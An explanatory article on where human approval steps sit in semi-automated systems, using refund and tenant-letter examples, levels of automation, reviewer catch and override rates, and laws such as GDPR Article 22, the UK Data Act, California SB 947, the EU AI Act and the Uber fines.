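# When human approval is required in semi-automated systems

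## What an approval step is and where it can sit

In a semi-automated system, software produces content or decisions, and a person acts on some or all of them before they take effect. Such systems propose refunds, shortlist job applicants, flag insurance claims and draft letters. An approval step holds an output until a human reviewer accepts, changes or rejects it. Where an organisation puts this step determines which errors a person can prevent rather than correct afterwards.

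### From input to effect

Suppose a customer of an online shop asks for £60 back because a kettle arrived cracked. Software collects the order and delivery records and the customer's message. It compares the claim with the shop's refund policy, estimates how likely the claim is to be genuine, and proposes a refusal. If the shop has an approval step, the proposal sits in a queue until an employee opens it, looks at the record and either confirms the refusal or changes it to a payment. The customer gets an answer only after that. Without the approval step, the refusal goes out seconds after the request came in.

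Suppose an employee of a housing association needs to write to a tenant who is behind on the rent. Software looks up the account balance and drafts a letter that states the amount owed and sets a payment deadline. The employee reads the draft, notices that the balance leaves out last week's payment, corrects the figure and sends the letter. The software's output is content rather than a decision, but it still affects the tenant, who may borrow money to meet the deadline.

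In both cases the approval step sits between the finished output and its effect. After that point, a mistake can only be repaired, and some repairs work better than others. The shop can pay the £60 a week late with an apology. The housing association can send a corrected letter, but that doesn't undo the loan the tenant has already taken out.

### Four arrangements

An organisation can involve a person in four ways, which differ in what happens when that person does nothing.

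| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | What it can prevent | What it can only repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each output | Every output waits | Any error the reviewer notices | Errors the reviewer misses |
| Approval of selected outputs | Selected outputs wait; the rest take effect | Errors the reviewer notices among the selected outputs | Missed errors, and all errors among the outputs nobody reviewed |
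| Monitoring with power to stop | Outputs take effect | Further errors after the stop | Errors that took effect before the stop |
| Review after a complaint | The output has already taken effect | Repeats of the error, if the organisation corrects the system | The error behind the complaint |

When an employee must approve each output, they see every wrong one. But the shop also pays for their time on claims that needed no attention, and every customer waits.

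Approval of selected outputs, or selective automation, reduces the amount of review by letting some outputs take effect without it. How many errors are stopped then depends on both the selection and the reviewer. Suppose the software gets 50 of 1,000 refund decisions wrong. The shop sends 200 decisions to a reviewer, including 35 of the wrong ones, and the reviewer catches 21, or 42% of all the errors. Of the 29 errors that take effect, 15 were never sent to the reviewer and 14 were missed in review. Reducing the first group requires a better selection rule, while reducing the second requires better review.

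Selection also changes the reviewer's work. If the shop sends only the cases that the software handles unreliably, the reviewer sees only hard ones. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described a similar problem in industrial plants, where the usual approach left the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. She argued that automation may expand the problems with the human operator rather than eliminate them.

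Under monitoring, the system acts without waiting for approval, while a supervisor watches its outputs, or a summary of them, and can halt it. This works best against errors that occur one after another. If a faulty update causes the software to refuse every claim from one delivery depot, a supervisor who notices and halts the system at noon prevents more refusals that afternoon but not the ones already sent that morning. The halt also delays every correct refund until someone restarts the system.

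A supervisor who monitors an automatic system prevents nothing unless they also recognise the failure and have the means to intervene. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) listed six tasks for such a supervisor: planning, giving the system commands, monitoring it, discovering when it fails or finishes, intervening, and learning from experience. The job itself can make failures harder to recognise. According to the US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983), automation had created more and more posts with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". The FAA, the US aviation regulator, tells designers to give users an active role at every level of automation because awareness of a system's state "cannot be sustained passively". These last two sources concern operators of technical systems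 rather than office staff, but a supervisor of refund decisions who sees hundreds of unremarkable cases a day is in much the same position.

Review after a complaint comes last, and it happens only if someone complains. The customer with the cracked kettle may complain, but a customer who received £60 by mistake has no reason to, so the shop hears about some kinds of error more than others. People who do not know that a decision was wrong, or who think £60 is not worth the trouble, also stay silent. Complaints are still useful alongside any of the other arrangements, because every reviewer misses some errors.

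### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the literature describes these arrangements by a person's position relative to "the loop", the running process that turns inputs into effects. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) defines a person in the loop as someone who takes an active part in the running system, and a person on the loop as someone who supervises it and intervenes only when necessary. With people out of the loop, the system operates without direct human intervention. A reviewer who approves each output is therefore in the loop, and a supervisor who monitors the system is on it. Under selective automation, the reviewer is in the loop for some cases and out of it for the rest. If a person reviews a decision only after a complaint, that person was out of the loop when the decision took effect.

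Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. *Humans in the loop* (Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, 2025) applies "human in the loop" to any design that builds oversight, intervention and collaboration into a decision-making system "at strategic points", which is broad enough to cover a supervisor with a stop button. If a supplier says its product keeps a human in the loop, that doesn't necessarily mean any output waits for approval.

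Even where outputs do wait, reviewers can have very different powers. Chiodo and colleagues model the person as a source of answers that the machine consults, and they count a question to that person as real only if the answer can change what the machine produces. The option to halt the process does not count. They illustrate the distinction with a route planner:

- If the planner presents one route for the driver to accept or reject, the driver can block the result but not shape it. They class this as "trivial monitoring", even though the route waits for an answer.
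- If the planner presents several routes and the driver picks one, the driver makes a real choice at the end of the process ("endpoint action").
- If driver and planner work out the destination, the timing and the stops together, the driver shapes the result throughout ("involved interaction").

An approval step with only an accept button and a reject button falls into the first class. Chiodo and colleagues accept that the power to stop a process can be crucial to safety. But when a reviewer rejects a decision to refuse a refund, the customer still has no refund, and somebody still has to decide the claim. Chiodo and colleagues also suspect that people limited to "proceed" or "halt" are particularly prone to fatigue, automation bias and a lack of courage to halt, because the role is passive.

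Correcting a wrong output requires more skill than blocking it, because the reviewer must be able to do the task rather than just recognise that something is wrong. The housing association may have plenty of staff who can spot an implausible balance but few who can recalculate it. In that case, it makes sense for the first group to reject drafts and pass them to the second.

### Levels of automation

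One source of the idea that automation comes in degrees is *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. It proposed levels of automation to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not, according to Sheridan's later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*.

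Most readers know the levels from a condensed list of ten. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers a complete set of options at level 2, a shortlist at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. From level 7 upwards it acts first. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

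The important boundary in designing an approval step is between levels 5 and 6. If the reviewer is ill, busy or asleep, the refund is held up at level 5 but goes through at level 6. A veto window can look like approval on a process diagram, but it protects only while someone is watching. It does let a person stop an individual output before it takes effect, which ordinary monitoring often does not.

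The condensed list leaves out much of the original table. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) point out in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that the table ran to three pages and set the person's functions beside the computer's, with arrows between them. The functions included requesting options, getting options, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the person about it. Approval was therefore a separate function from both the choice and the execution. Johnson and colleagues also noticed that the description of level 6 has the computer inform the person "in plenty of time to stop it", yet the table has no function for stopping. The same omission is easy to make in an office system, where a supervisor may be authorized to halt refunds but have no button to do it.

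Johnson and colleagues make a more basic objection, that the levels do not form a true scale. If the computer filters the options and the person has no other way of learning what they were, it is far from obvious who holds the power, even though getting the options looks like a humbler job than choosing among them. The original title also limited the levels to "a single elemental decisive step", but later writers applied them to whole systems. A refund service contains many such steps, so a single level for the entire service would mean little. Johnson and colleagues quote Sheridan expressing surprise at how seriously people had taken the levels, and according to the textbook, they were never meant as design guidance in the original report.

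Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with part of this problem by dividing the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A designer can automate each of them to a different degree. Applied to the two examples, the division might look like this:

| Function | Refund | Letter |
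|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Software collects all the records | Software looks up the balance; the employee adds what the tenant said by phone |
| Analysing it | Software checks the policy and estimates whether the claim is genuine | The employee judges how serious the arrears are |
| Choosing | Software proposes; the reviewer approves or changes | Software drafts the wording; the employee edits it |
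| Acting | Software pays or refuses once the reviewer has approved | The employee sends the letter |

Both processes have an approval step, but the employee who writes to the tenant knows something about the case that the software does not, while the refund reviewer knows only what the software has collected. If the software failed to retrieve the customer's photograph of the crack, even a careful reviewer may confirm the refusal. An approval step at the point of choice therefore offers little protection against errors in gathering information unless the reviewer can look at the sources.

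Experimental evidence also suggests that the choice of function matters. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* found that performance in a dynamic control task was significantly worse when person and computer generated the options jointly than when either did so alone. Automating the selection of options lowered the operators' workload and improved their awareness of the situation, but it raised performance only slightly. Controlling a changing process differs from reviewing a queue of refunds, so the results may not carry over. Still, they are evidence against assuming that adding a person to any part of a process must improve it.

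### Why organisations require approval

Organisations have three main reasons to require approval, and the same approval step can serve one of them well and another badly.

The most straightforward reason to require human approval is a legal duty. Wagner and colleagues cite the EU's AI Act among the rules that require human oversight for high-risk uses, and they insist that the person's contribution must be meaningful rather than a rubber stamp. The legal tests of human involvement apply no matter how accurate the software is.

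The harm an error could do also matters. Wagner and colleagues trace the case for human oversight to the serious harm that faulty automated decisions can cause, for instance when a system lacks context or fails to recognise an unusual case. Ivanov (2022), in *Automated decision-making*, argues similarly from conceptual analysis rather than experiment. He would leave people out of the loop for quick, standardised, frequent decisions where a mistake does little harm, and would involve them in complex decisions with uncertain outcomes and significant ethical issues. The £60 refund fits the first description fairly well, but a letter threatening eviction does not.

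The third reason to require approval is to make decisions more acceptable to the people they affect. Customers or tenants may object to a decision that no person has reviewed, and some may avoid the service, which lowers its uptake (how often people choose to use an automated system or agree to be subject to it). An approval step might reassure them even if the reviewer hardly ever changes a decision, but it would then do almost nothing to reduce the harm from errors. An organisation therefore needs to know which of the three purposes its approval step is meant to serve.

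### Terms for judging a reviewer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer detects. The override rate is the share of all reviewed outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects.

The catch rate and the override rate are easy to confuse. In the refund example, 35 wrong decisions reached the reviewer, who noticed 21 of them, a catch rate of 60%. If the reviewer changed those 21 and also 9 correct decisions, that makes 30 changes in 200 cases, an override rate of 15%. But a reviewer who changed 30 correct decisions and no wrong ones would have the same override rate and a catch rate of zero. The shop can get the override rate from its logs, but to work out the catch rate it has to know which decisions were wrong.

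## Checking whether the law requires a person to decide

Most laws on automated decisions apply only to decisions about individual people that seriously affect them. They will rarely apply when a shop's software refuses a £60 refund, but almost certainly will when a housing association's software decides whose tenancy to end. Rules on published content apply instead to the material and its release.

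The usual test is whether a decision has a legal effect on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The UK data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives examples in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Refusing a visa or a benefit has a legal effect. Automatically refusing an online credit application has a similarly significant effect, but recommending a film usually does not. The same kind of decision can be serious for one person and trivial for another. If an organisation cannot reliably tell which people a decision would seriously affect, the ICO advises it to apply the legal safeguards to everyone.

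Not every output counts as a decision. On the ICO's reading, a business that chooses which payment cards to accept has made the decision itself, and the software that rejects other cards only applies it. By the same reasoning, a fixed rule against refunds after 30 days is the shop's decision, whereas estimating whether a customer is lying involves a judgement by the system.

### What the rules demand

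The rules differ mainly in when a person must be involved. Some require a person to decide before anything takes effect, while others let the automated decision take effect and give the affected person a way to reach a human afterwards. The general oversight duty in the EU's AI Act concerns how companies build a system, and it can apply alongside any of the other rules.

| What the rule demands | Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who or what falls outside |
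|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides, unless an exception applies | EU GDPR, Article 22 | Applies since May 2018; proposal to reword it still pending in August 2026 | Decisions without a serious effect; decisions about companies |
| A person decides to suspend or close a platform worker's account | EU Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | Deadline for national laws: 2 December 2026 | People who do not work through a digital labour platform |
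| A person decides wherever officials have discretion | Germany, section 35a VwVfG | In force since 2017 | Private firms; tax and social security offices, which have their own rules |
| A person takes the final decision at the two higher impact levels | Canada, Directive on Automated Decision-Making | In force | Private firms; provincial governments |
| A person corroborates the output before the employer acts on it | California SB 947 | Signed 30 September 2026; applies from 1 July 2027 | Independent contractors; job applicants; some unionised staff |
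| Two people confirm a biometric match | EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Postponed to 2 December 2027 | One-to-one identity checks; some police and border uses |
| The affected person can obtain human intervention afterwards | UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | In force since 5 February 2026 | Decisions without a serious effect; decisions about companies |
| The affected person can opt out or appeal to a human | California regulations on automated decision-making technology | In force; duties for significant decisions start 1 January 2027 | Public bodies; most non-profits; smaller businesses |
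| The affected person can obtain review after an adverse outcome | Colorado SB 26-189 | Applies from January 2027 | People whose outcome was not adverse |
| Qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints | EU Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Applies since February 2024 | Micro and small platforms |
| Providers build the system so that people can oversee it | EU AI Act, Article 14 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Systems that are not high-risk |

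### The EU prohibition and its exceptions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits significant decisions based solely on automated processing unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain its own safeguards. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use special category data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

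The contract exception is narrow. Under the joint guidelines of the EU's data protection authorities, an organisation must consider whether a less intrusive method would work. According to the guidelines, an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post may need software to make a shortlist. An employer with 60 applications would find that need hard to justify, however much time the software saved.

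A decision can still fall under Article 22 when a person has to approve it. The Court of Justice of the EU showed why in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), decided in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores to predict whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to explain her score and delete data she considered wrong. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and argued that it only supplied information and the lender made the decision.

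The court disagreed and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the referring German court, a low score led to a refusal in almost every case. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have no duty to tell her.

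The judgment matters to buyers and sellers of scores because a supplier may be making the decisions that its customers believe they are making. A customer's approval step does not protect the supplier if the customer's staff nearly always follow the score. The court did not set a percentage at which reliance counts as strong. How often a lender's staff override the score would be relevant evidence but not conclusive, because they might follow it closely after checking each case and finding the score right.

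Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would turn the article from a right of the individual into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that an organisation could then decide by automated means alone even where a human alternative was available, which would make the contract exception much easier to use. PPC Land still described the legal text as "in flux" in August 2026, and the existing article applies until the EU adopts a new one.

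People who work through digital platforms have stronger protection under the Platform Work Directive of 2024. Its Article 10 requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account, with no exception for contracts or consent. The protection also covers self-employed workers. But directives take effect through national legislation, so a platform has to check the law of each country where it operates.

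### The UK permits most automated decisions

The UK has moved away from the EU's approach. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, 2026). The ICO describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, 2026).

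An organisation in the UK may therefore refuse a loan or reject a job applicant without any human involvement, provided that it has four safeguards. It must give people information about such decisions and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The organisation must have someone available to intervene after a decision, though the law does not require anyone to approve it first.

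Two restrictions remain. First, a significant decision based even partly on special category data may be solely automated only if the person has explicitly consented to the organisation using all the data behind the decision, or if a contract or law makes the decision necessary and there is also a substantial public interest. If a housing association's software takes into account a mention of illness in a tenant's message, this restriction may apply even though the decision otherwise concerns only rent. Second, automated decisions may not rely on "recognised legitimate interest", a legal basis for certain pre-approved public interest purposes.

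The Act does not define meaningful human involvement in detail. It requires organisations to consider, among other things, how far a decision relies on profiling. It also lets the government specify by regulation what does or does not count, so the test could change without another Act of Parliament.

Police and intelligence services have separate rules. For law enforcement, a decision is significant only if it has adverse effects, and the authority may set aside the usual safeguards for reasons such as national security if it reconsiders the decision promptly with meaningful human involvement. The intelligence services have a much looser test. Their rules on entirely automated decisions do not apply to a process that includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". Read literally, this exempts a process even if the official never uses that opportunity.

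### California and Colorado

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, says an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). An employer that relies primarily on the system's output must direct a person to corroborate the decision. That person may use the data behind the output or other material such as personnel files, work samples and witness interviews. If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

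A reviewer can thus satisfy the corroboration rule with the same data the system used. Suppose a faulty door sensor records an employee as late on nine mornings. A reviewer who checks the system's conclusion against the sensor log will find nine late arrivals and may confirm the warning. The reviewer would discover the error only by asking the employee or a colleague, which the law permits but does not require.

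The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a human reviewed and corroborated the output. The employee can then ask for a description of their own data that the system used. In a dispute, once someone has shown that the employer used a system for the decision, the employer must prove that it followed the rules or did not rely primarily on the system. This burden of proof matters because SB 947 does not define "primarily".

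Enforcement is fairly weak. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, and according to the National Law Review (2026), employees cannot sue for lost wages or emotional distress under the law. They depend mainly on the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, although they can seek civil penalties on the state's behalf. The law exempts parties to a collective agreement that explicitly waives it and protects against algorithmic management, as well as certain aviation, defence and space work under federal rules.

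Separate regulations from California's privacy agency cover automated decision-making technology in finance, housing, education, employment and healthcare. They apply when a business uses the technology's output to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making. The business must notify people beforehand, explain the decision on request and let them opt out. In many cases it need not offer an opt-out if people can appeal to someone with the authority to overturn the decision. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. Unlike SB 947, the regulations cover independent contractors, but they apply only to businesses subject to the state's consumer privacy law, such as those with annual revenue above about $26.6 million.

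Colorado's SB 26-189, which applies from January 2027, lets people ask for human review after an adverse outcome. By the time a rejected applicant asks, the organisation may have let the flat or filled the job.

### Public authorities and online platforms

Rules for public authorities often depend on the type of decision. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, sorts systems into four levels by their likely impact on people's rights, health, economic interests and the environment. The effects range from minor and reversible at level I to very serious and irreversible at level IV. Departments may fully automate decisions at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

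In Germany, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act (VwVfG) allows an authority to fully automate a decision only if a specific legal provision permits this and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. A fixed fee based on a vehicle's engine size could meet the second condition. If the law says that an authority "may" revoke a permit, an official has to weigh the circumstances, so the decision cannot be fully automated.

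Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires appropriately qualified staff to supervise an online platform's decisions on user complaints, and bars the platform from making those decisions solely by automated means. Software may make the original decision to remove content or suspend an account, and users have at least six months afterward to complain.

### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act does not require human approval for most systems, although it is often cited as doing so. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias.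 Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve every output. The oversight measures have to match the risk, so approval of each output may be appropriate for one system and monitoring with a stop button for another. A bank has to check the GDPR separately, because it can satisfy Article 14 through monitoring and still break the GDPR if its software refuses loans without human review and no exception applies.

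The AI Act contains one strict approval rule. It covers remote biometric identification systems, such as cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match from such a system until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the requirement for a second person as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. The rule doesn't cover systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be, such as a face scan to unlock an account.

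These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

### What counts as human involvement

For most of these laws, the hardest practical question is whether the person in the process really takes part in the decision. The ICO's draft gives the most detailed answer. It lists five criteria, which it describes as non-exhaustive. The reviewer should:

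- assess the decision at a point where the review can actually affect the outcome;
- have the ability to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The criteria apply to every decision about a person. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late several times, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. That is meaningful involvement, even though the system flagged the employee. In another, a bank's software sets credit limits, and the decision is solely automated because a person looks at a case only if the customer challenges it.

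The review must happen before the organisation applies the decision to the individual, while the reviewer can still change it. Entering the data does not count as review, and neither does designing the system, because the designer has no influence over a particular case. The ICO also wants organisations to record how the reviewer was involved.

Under its position on spot checks, reviewing some automated decisions does not change the legal status of the others. If a lender's software produces 1,000 refusals and an employee properly reviews 200 of them, the other 800 are still solely automated. The lender can issue those 800 in the UK if the safeguards are in place, but in the EU each one needs an exception under Article 22. Spot checks may still be a good way to find faults in the system.

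These criteria remain provisional. The ICO (2026) consulted on the draft from 31 March to 29 May. Mondaq (2026) reported that the final version would appear in the summer, but the ICO's *Technology* page later listed it for "Winter 2026". The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still called the guidance "forthcoming". A statutory code of practice should follow in 2027, according to Mondaq, and courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases. Courts have no such duty to consider the draft, but it is the best available indication of how the regulator will judge an approval step.

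Other regulators have set or proposed similar tests. California's regulations on automated decision-making technology require the reviewer to know how to interpret the output, to analyse it together with any other relevant information, and to have the authority to change the decision. In March 2025 the Dutch data protection authority consulted on a draft that, according to PPC Land's summary, would require reviewers to have genuine authority to overrule the system and to use it when a case calls for it. Neither the UK draft nor the California regulations set a minimum review time, but a very short review can still count against an organisation because it may show that the reviewer could not have read the file.

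The ICO's research on recruitment suggests that organisations often misjudge their own processes. Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO gathered information from more than 30 employers that volunteered. Many said their tools only supported human decisions, but Inside Privacy reports that there was often no meaningful human involvement. According to Mondaq, some employers did not know, or did not acknowledge, that they were making solely automated decisions. As a result, employers often did not tell candidates about the automation or give them the safeguards they were entitled to.

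Because the employers volunteered, the findings cannot show how common the problem is among employers in general. But the mistake is understandable. If software scores 500 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 40 applications, the recruiter may feel that a person chose whom to interview, even though the software made the decision for the other 460.

The ICO's report also described some good practice, such as offering telephone interviews to disabled applicants who could not use an automated assessment. It found that the public saw some value in software that filters CVs but was more wary of online behavioural assessments. Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026) adds that the regulator expects employers to monitor for bias, including through monthly reviews. This monitoring can reveal a pattern across hundreds of rejections, but it does not count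 as human involvement in any one of them.

### The Uber cases

Uber has received the largest GDPR penalty so far for automated decisions. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection regulator, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023, for failing to inform drivers properly, and €290 million in 2024, for transferring their data outside the EU.

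The third decision on the complaint, dated 17 August 2026, imposed a fine of €824,990,000. The Dutch authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software had monitored driving behaviour and customer ratings and had deactivated accounts without human involvement. It suspended drivers temporarily when it suspected fraud, for example because they seemed to have taken unnecessary detours or accepted trips they did not intend to complete. Drivers with low ratings could lose their accounts permanently. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about how these decisions worked. (DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (2026) dates the events to 2020 to 2022, but Reuters and the trade press give 2018 as the start.)

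Uber disputes much of this. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes other years, deactivations for other reasons, and temporary suspensions for suspected fraud. The authority has not published a total, so it is hard to judge how many people the system affected.

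The size of the fine depends on Uber's turnover as well as its conduct. PPC Land puts Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover at about €44.5 billion, which makes the fine about 1.85% of turnover, against a legal maximum of 4%. PPC Land reports that Uber has appealed, and courts have reduced or annulled other large GDPR fines. The authority says Uber has since ended the practice. Uber says its policies now include human review and a way for drivers to contest a suspension.

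The 2026 decision does not settle how much human intervention is enough for organisations that already have an approval step, because CNIL describes a case with "the complete absence of human intervention". The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had addressed that question in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber argued that members of a specialist team had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that their role had been much more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications the reviewers had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts. The court therefore treated the closures as automated decisions under Article 22.

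### A closed account under three sets of rules

Suppose a ride-hailing platform's software flags a driver for taking deliberate detours. An employee sees the driver's name, a risk score and a "confirm" button, and clicks the button four seconds later, which permanently closes the driver's account. The employee had the authority to reject the flag but did not open the trip records, which would have shown that the road was closed on two of the three days in question.

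**European Union.** Losing access to paid work is a significant effect, as the Dutch authority found in the Uber case. The click will probably not count as meaningful involvement. The platform can name the employee and show that they had authority to decide, but not that they considered anything beyond the score. If the click does not count, the closure is solely automated, and the platform needs one of the three exceptions. It could argue that preventing fraud is necessary for its contract with the driver, but it would have to explain why a person could not have looked at three trip records first. Even if that argument succeeded, the driver could demand human intervention and contest the closure.

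Suspending the account automatically and reviewing it the next day would not solve the problem. The Dutch authority's findings covered temporary deactivations too, since a suspended driver earns nothing. The Platform Work Directive goes further and requires a human to decide on suspensions where national law has put it into effect. If another company supplied the risk score and the platform almost always followed it, that company could also be responsible for an automated decision under the SCHUFA judgment.

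In the United Kingdom, the result of the test is likely to be the same, because an employee who saw only a score did not take the relevant data into account. The consequence is different in that the platform may close the account automatically, but it must inform the driver, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention if they ask for it. If the driver sends a photograph of the road closure, a second employee who clicks "confirm" in four seconds would be very unlikely to meet the duty to provide human intervention. If the flag also relied on a facial recognition check of who was driving, the platform would have to meet one of the stricter conditions before automating the decision, because biometric data used to identify someone is special category data.

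The EU and UK rules protect the driver whether or not the driver is an employee. In California, which law applies depends on the driver's employment status.

**California.** SB 947 protects only employees, and this wording excludes gig workers. No clause in the final text mentions them, although the National Law Review says that the bill contains a specific exemption for them. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that amendments replaced "workers" with "employees" and removed the "deactivation" of accounts from the main duties. Under Proposition 22, a ballot measure that voters approved in 2020, app-based drivers are independent contractors if the platform meets certain conditions, so SB 947 will not cover most of them.

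From 1 July 2027, the platform would have to corroborate the flag if the driver were an employee. A click after four seconds would be poor evidence that anyone had done so. The platform would also have to give the driver written notice that a human had reviewed and corroborated the output, and here that notice would be false.

The regulations on automated decision-making technology still give the contractor some protection. They treat suspending or terminating a contractor as a significant decision, and a reviewer who looked only at a score has not analysed the other relevant information. From 1 January 2027, a platform covered by the regulations must therefore give notice that it uses the technology, explain the decision on request, and offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can restore the account. It does not have to have a person check the trip records before it closes the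 account.

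## Deciding which generated content needs approval before release

Reviewing a letter involves more than reviewing a refund, which is a single proposal that is either right or wrong. A one-page letter may contain a dozen statements of fact, and the reviewer has to check each one, notice what the letter leaves out and consider how the recipient will understand it. A single error, such as a wrong payment deadline in a letter to a tenant, can make the letter misleading even if every other statement is correct.

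### Why generated text is hard to check

A wrong sentence in a fluent draft reads like the correct ones. A draft can also be faulty because it leaves out a question it should ask, even when every sentence is correct. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 online conversations between patients and their primary care physicians at a rural health system. In one conversation, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux was worried about constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested that the drug might require some change in diet. Her physician deleted this and asked whether she might be pregnant. A reviewer who only checked whether the draft's statements were true might well have sent it.

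Checking a draft can also take as long as writing one. To confirm a dose or a date, the reviewer has to open the same record they would need to write the reply themselves, and then fix the draft's wording. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author of the Dartmouth study, says colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. But he thinks a physician who has to change three quarters of a draft may spend longer on it than on a new reply, and he guesses that the benefit becomes substantial only when they edit less than 30%. These are his estimates, and the team has not yet measured how long physicians spend editing.

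Other research on patient messages is similarly mixed. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they did use. Many felt less burdened, but objective time savings were inconsistent. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses* (2025), a study of 75 health professionals in New York City, found that staff used 19.4% of the drafts. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that staff never answered, which gave staff drafts to read for messages that needed no reply.

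### Rules that attach consequences to review

Some laws let an organisation leave out a notice about AI if a suitable person has reviewed the content. California's new rules for lawyers are stricter and require a lawyer to both check the material and disclose the use of AI.

| Rule | Content covered | What a person must do | Effect of doing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | AI-generated or altered text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Review the substance or exercise editorial control; a person or organisation must also hold editorial responsibility | No AI label needed |
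| California AB 3030 | AI-generated messages to patients about their health | A licensed or certified health care provider reads and reviews the message | No AI disclaimer needed |
| California SB 574, citation rule | Every citation in a paper filed in court | An attorney responsible for the filing personally verifies it | The filing is permitted; disclosure of AI use is still required |
| California SB 574, duty to verify AI output | Any generative AI output an attorney uses in legal work | The attorney takes reasonable steps to verify it and correct errors | The attorney meets a professional duty; disclosure to the court is still required |

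### Public-interest text in the EU

Article 50(4) of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The consolidated text, in the European Commission's *Article 50*, requires an organisation to disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if it publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest. This duty does not apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and somebody also holds editorial responsibility for it.

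The exception covers text only. If a newspaper clones its presenter's voice for a podcast, it has to disclose this even if an editor has approved every word, because the recording is a deep fake under the Act.

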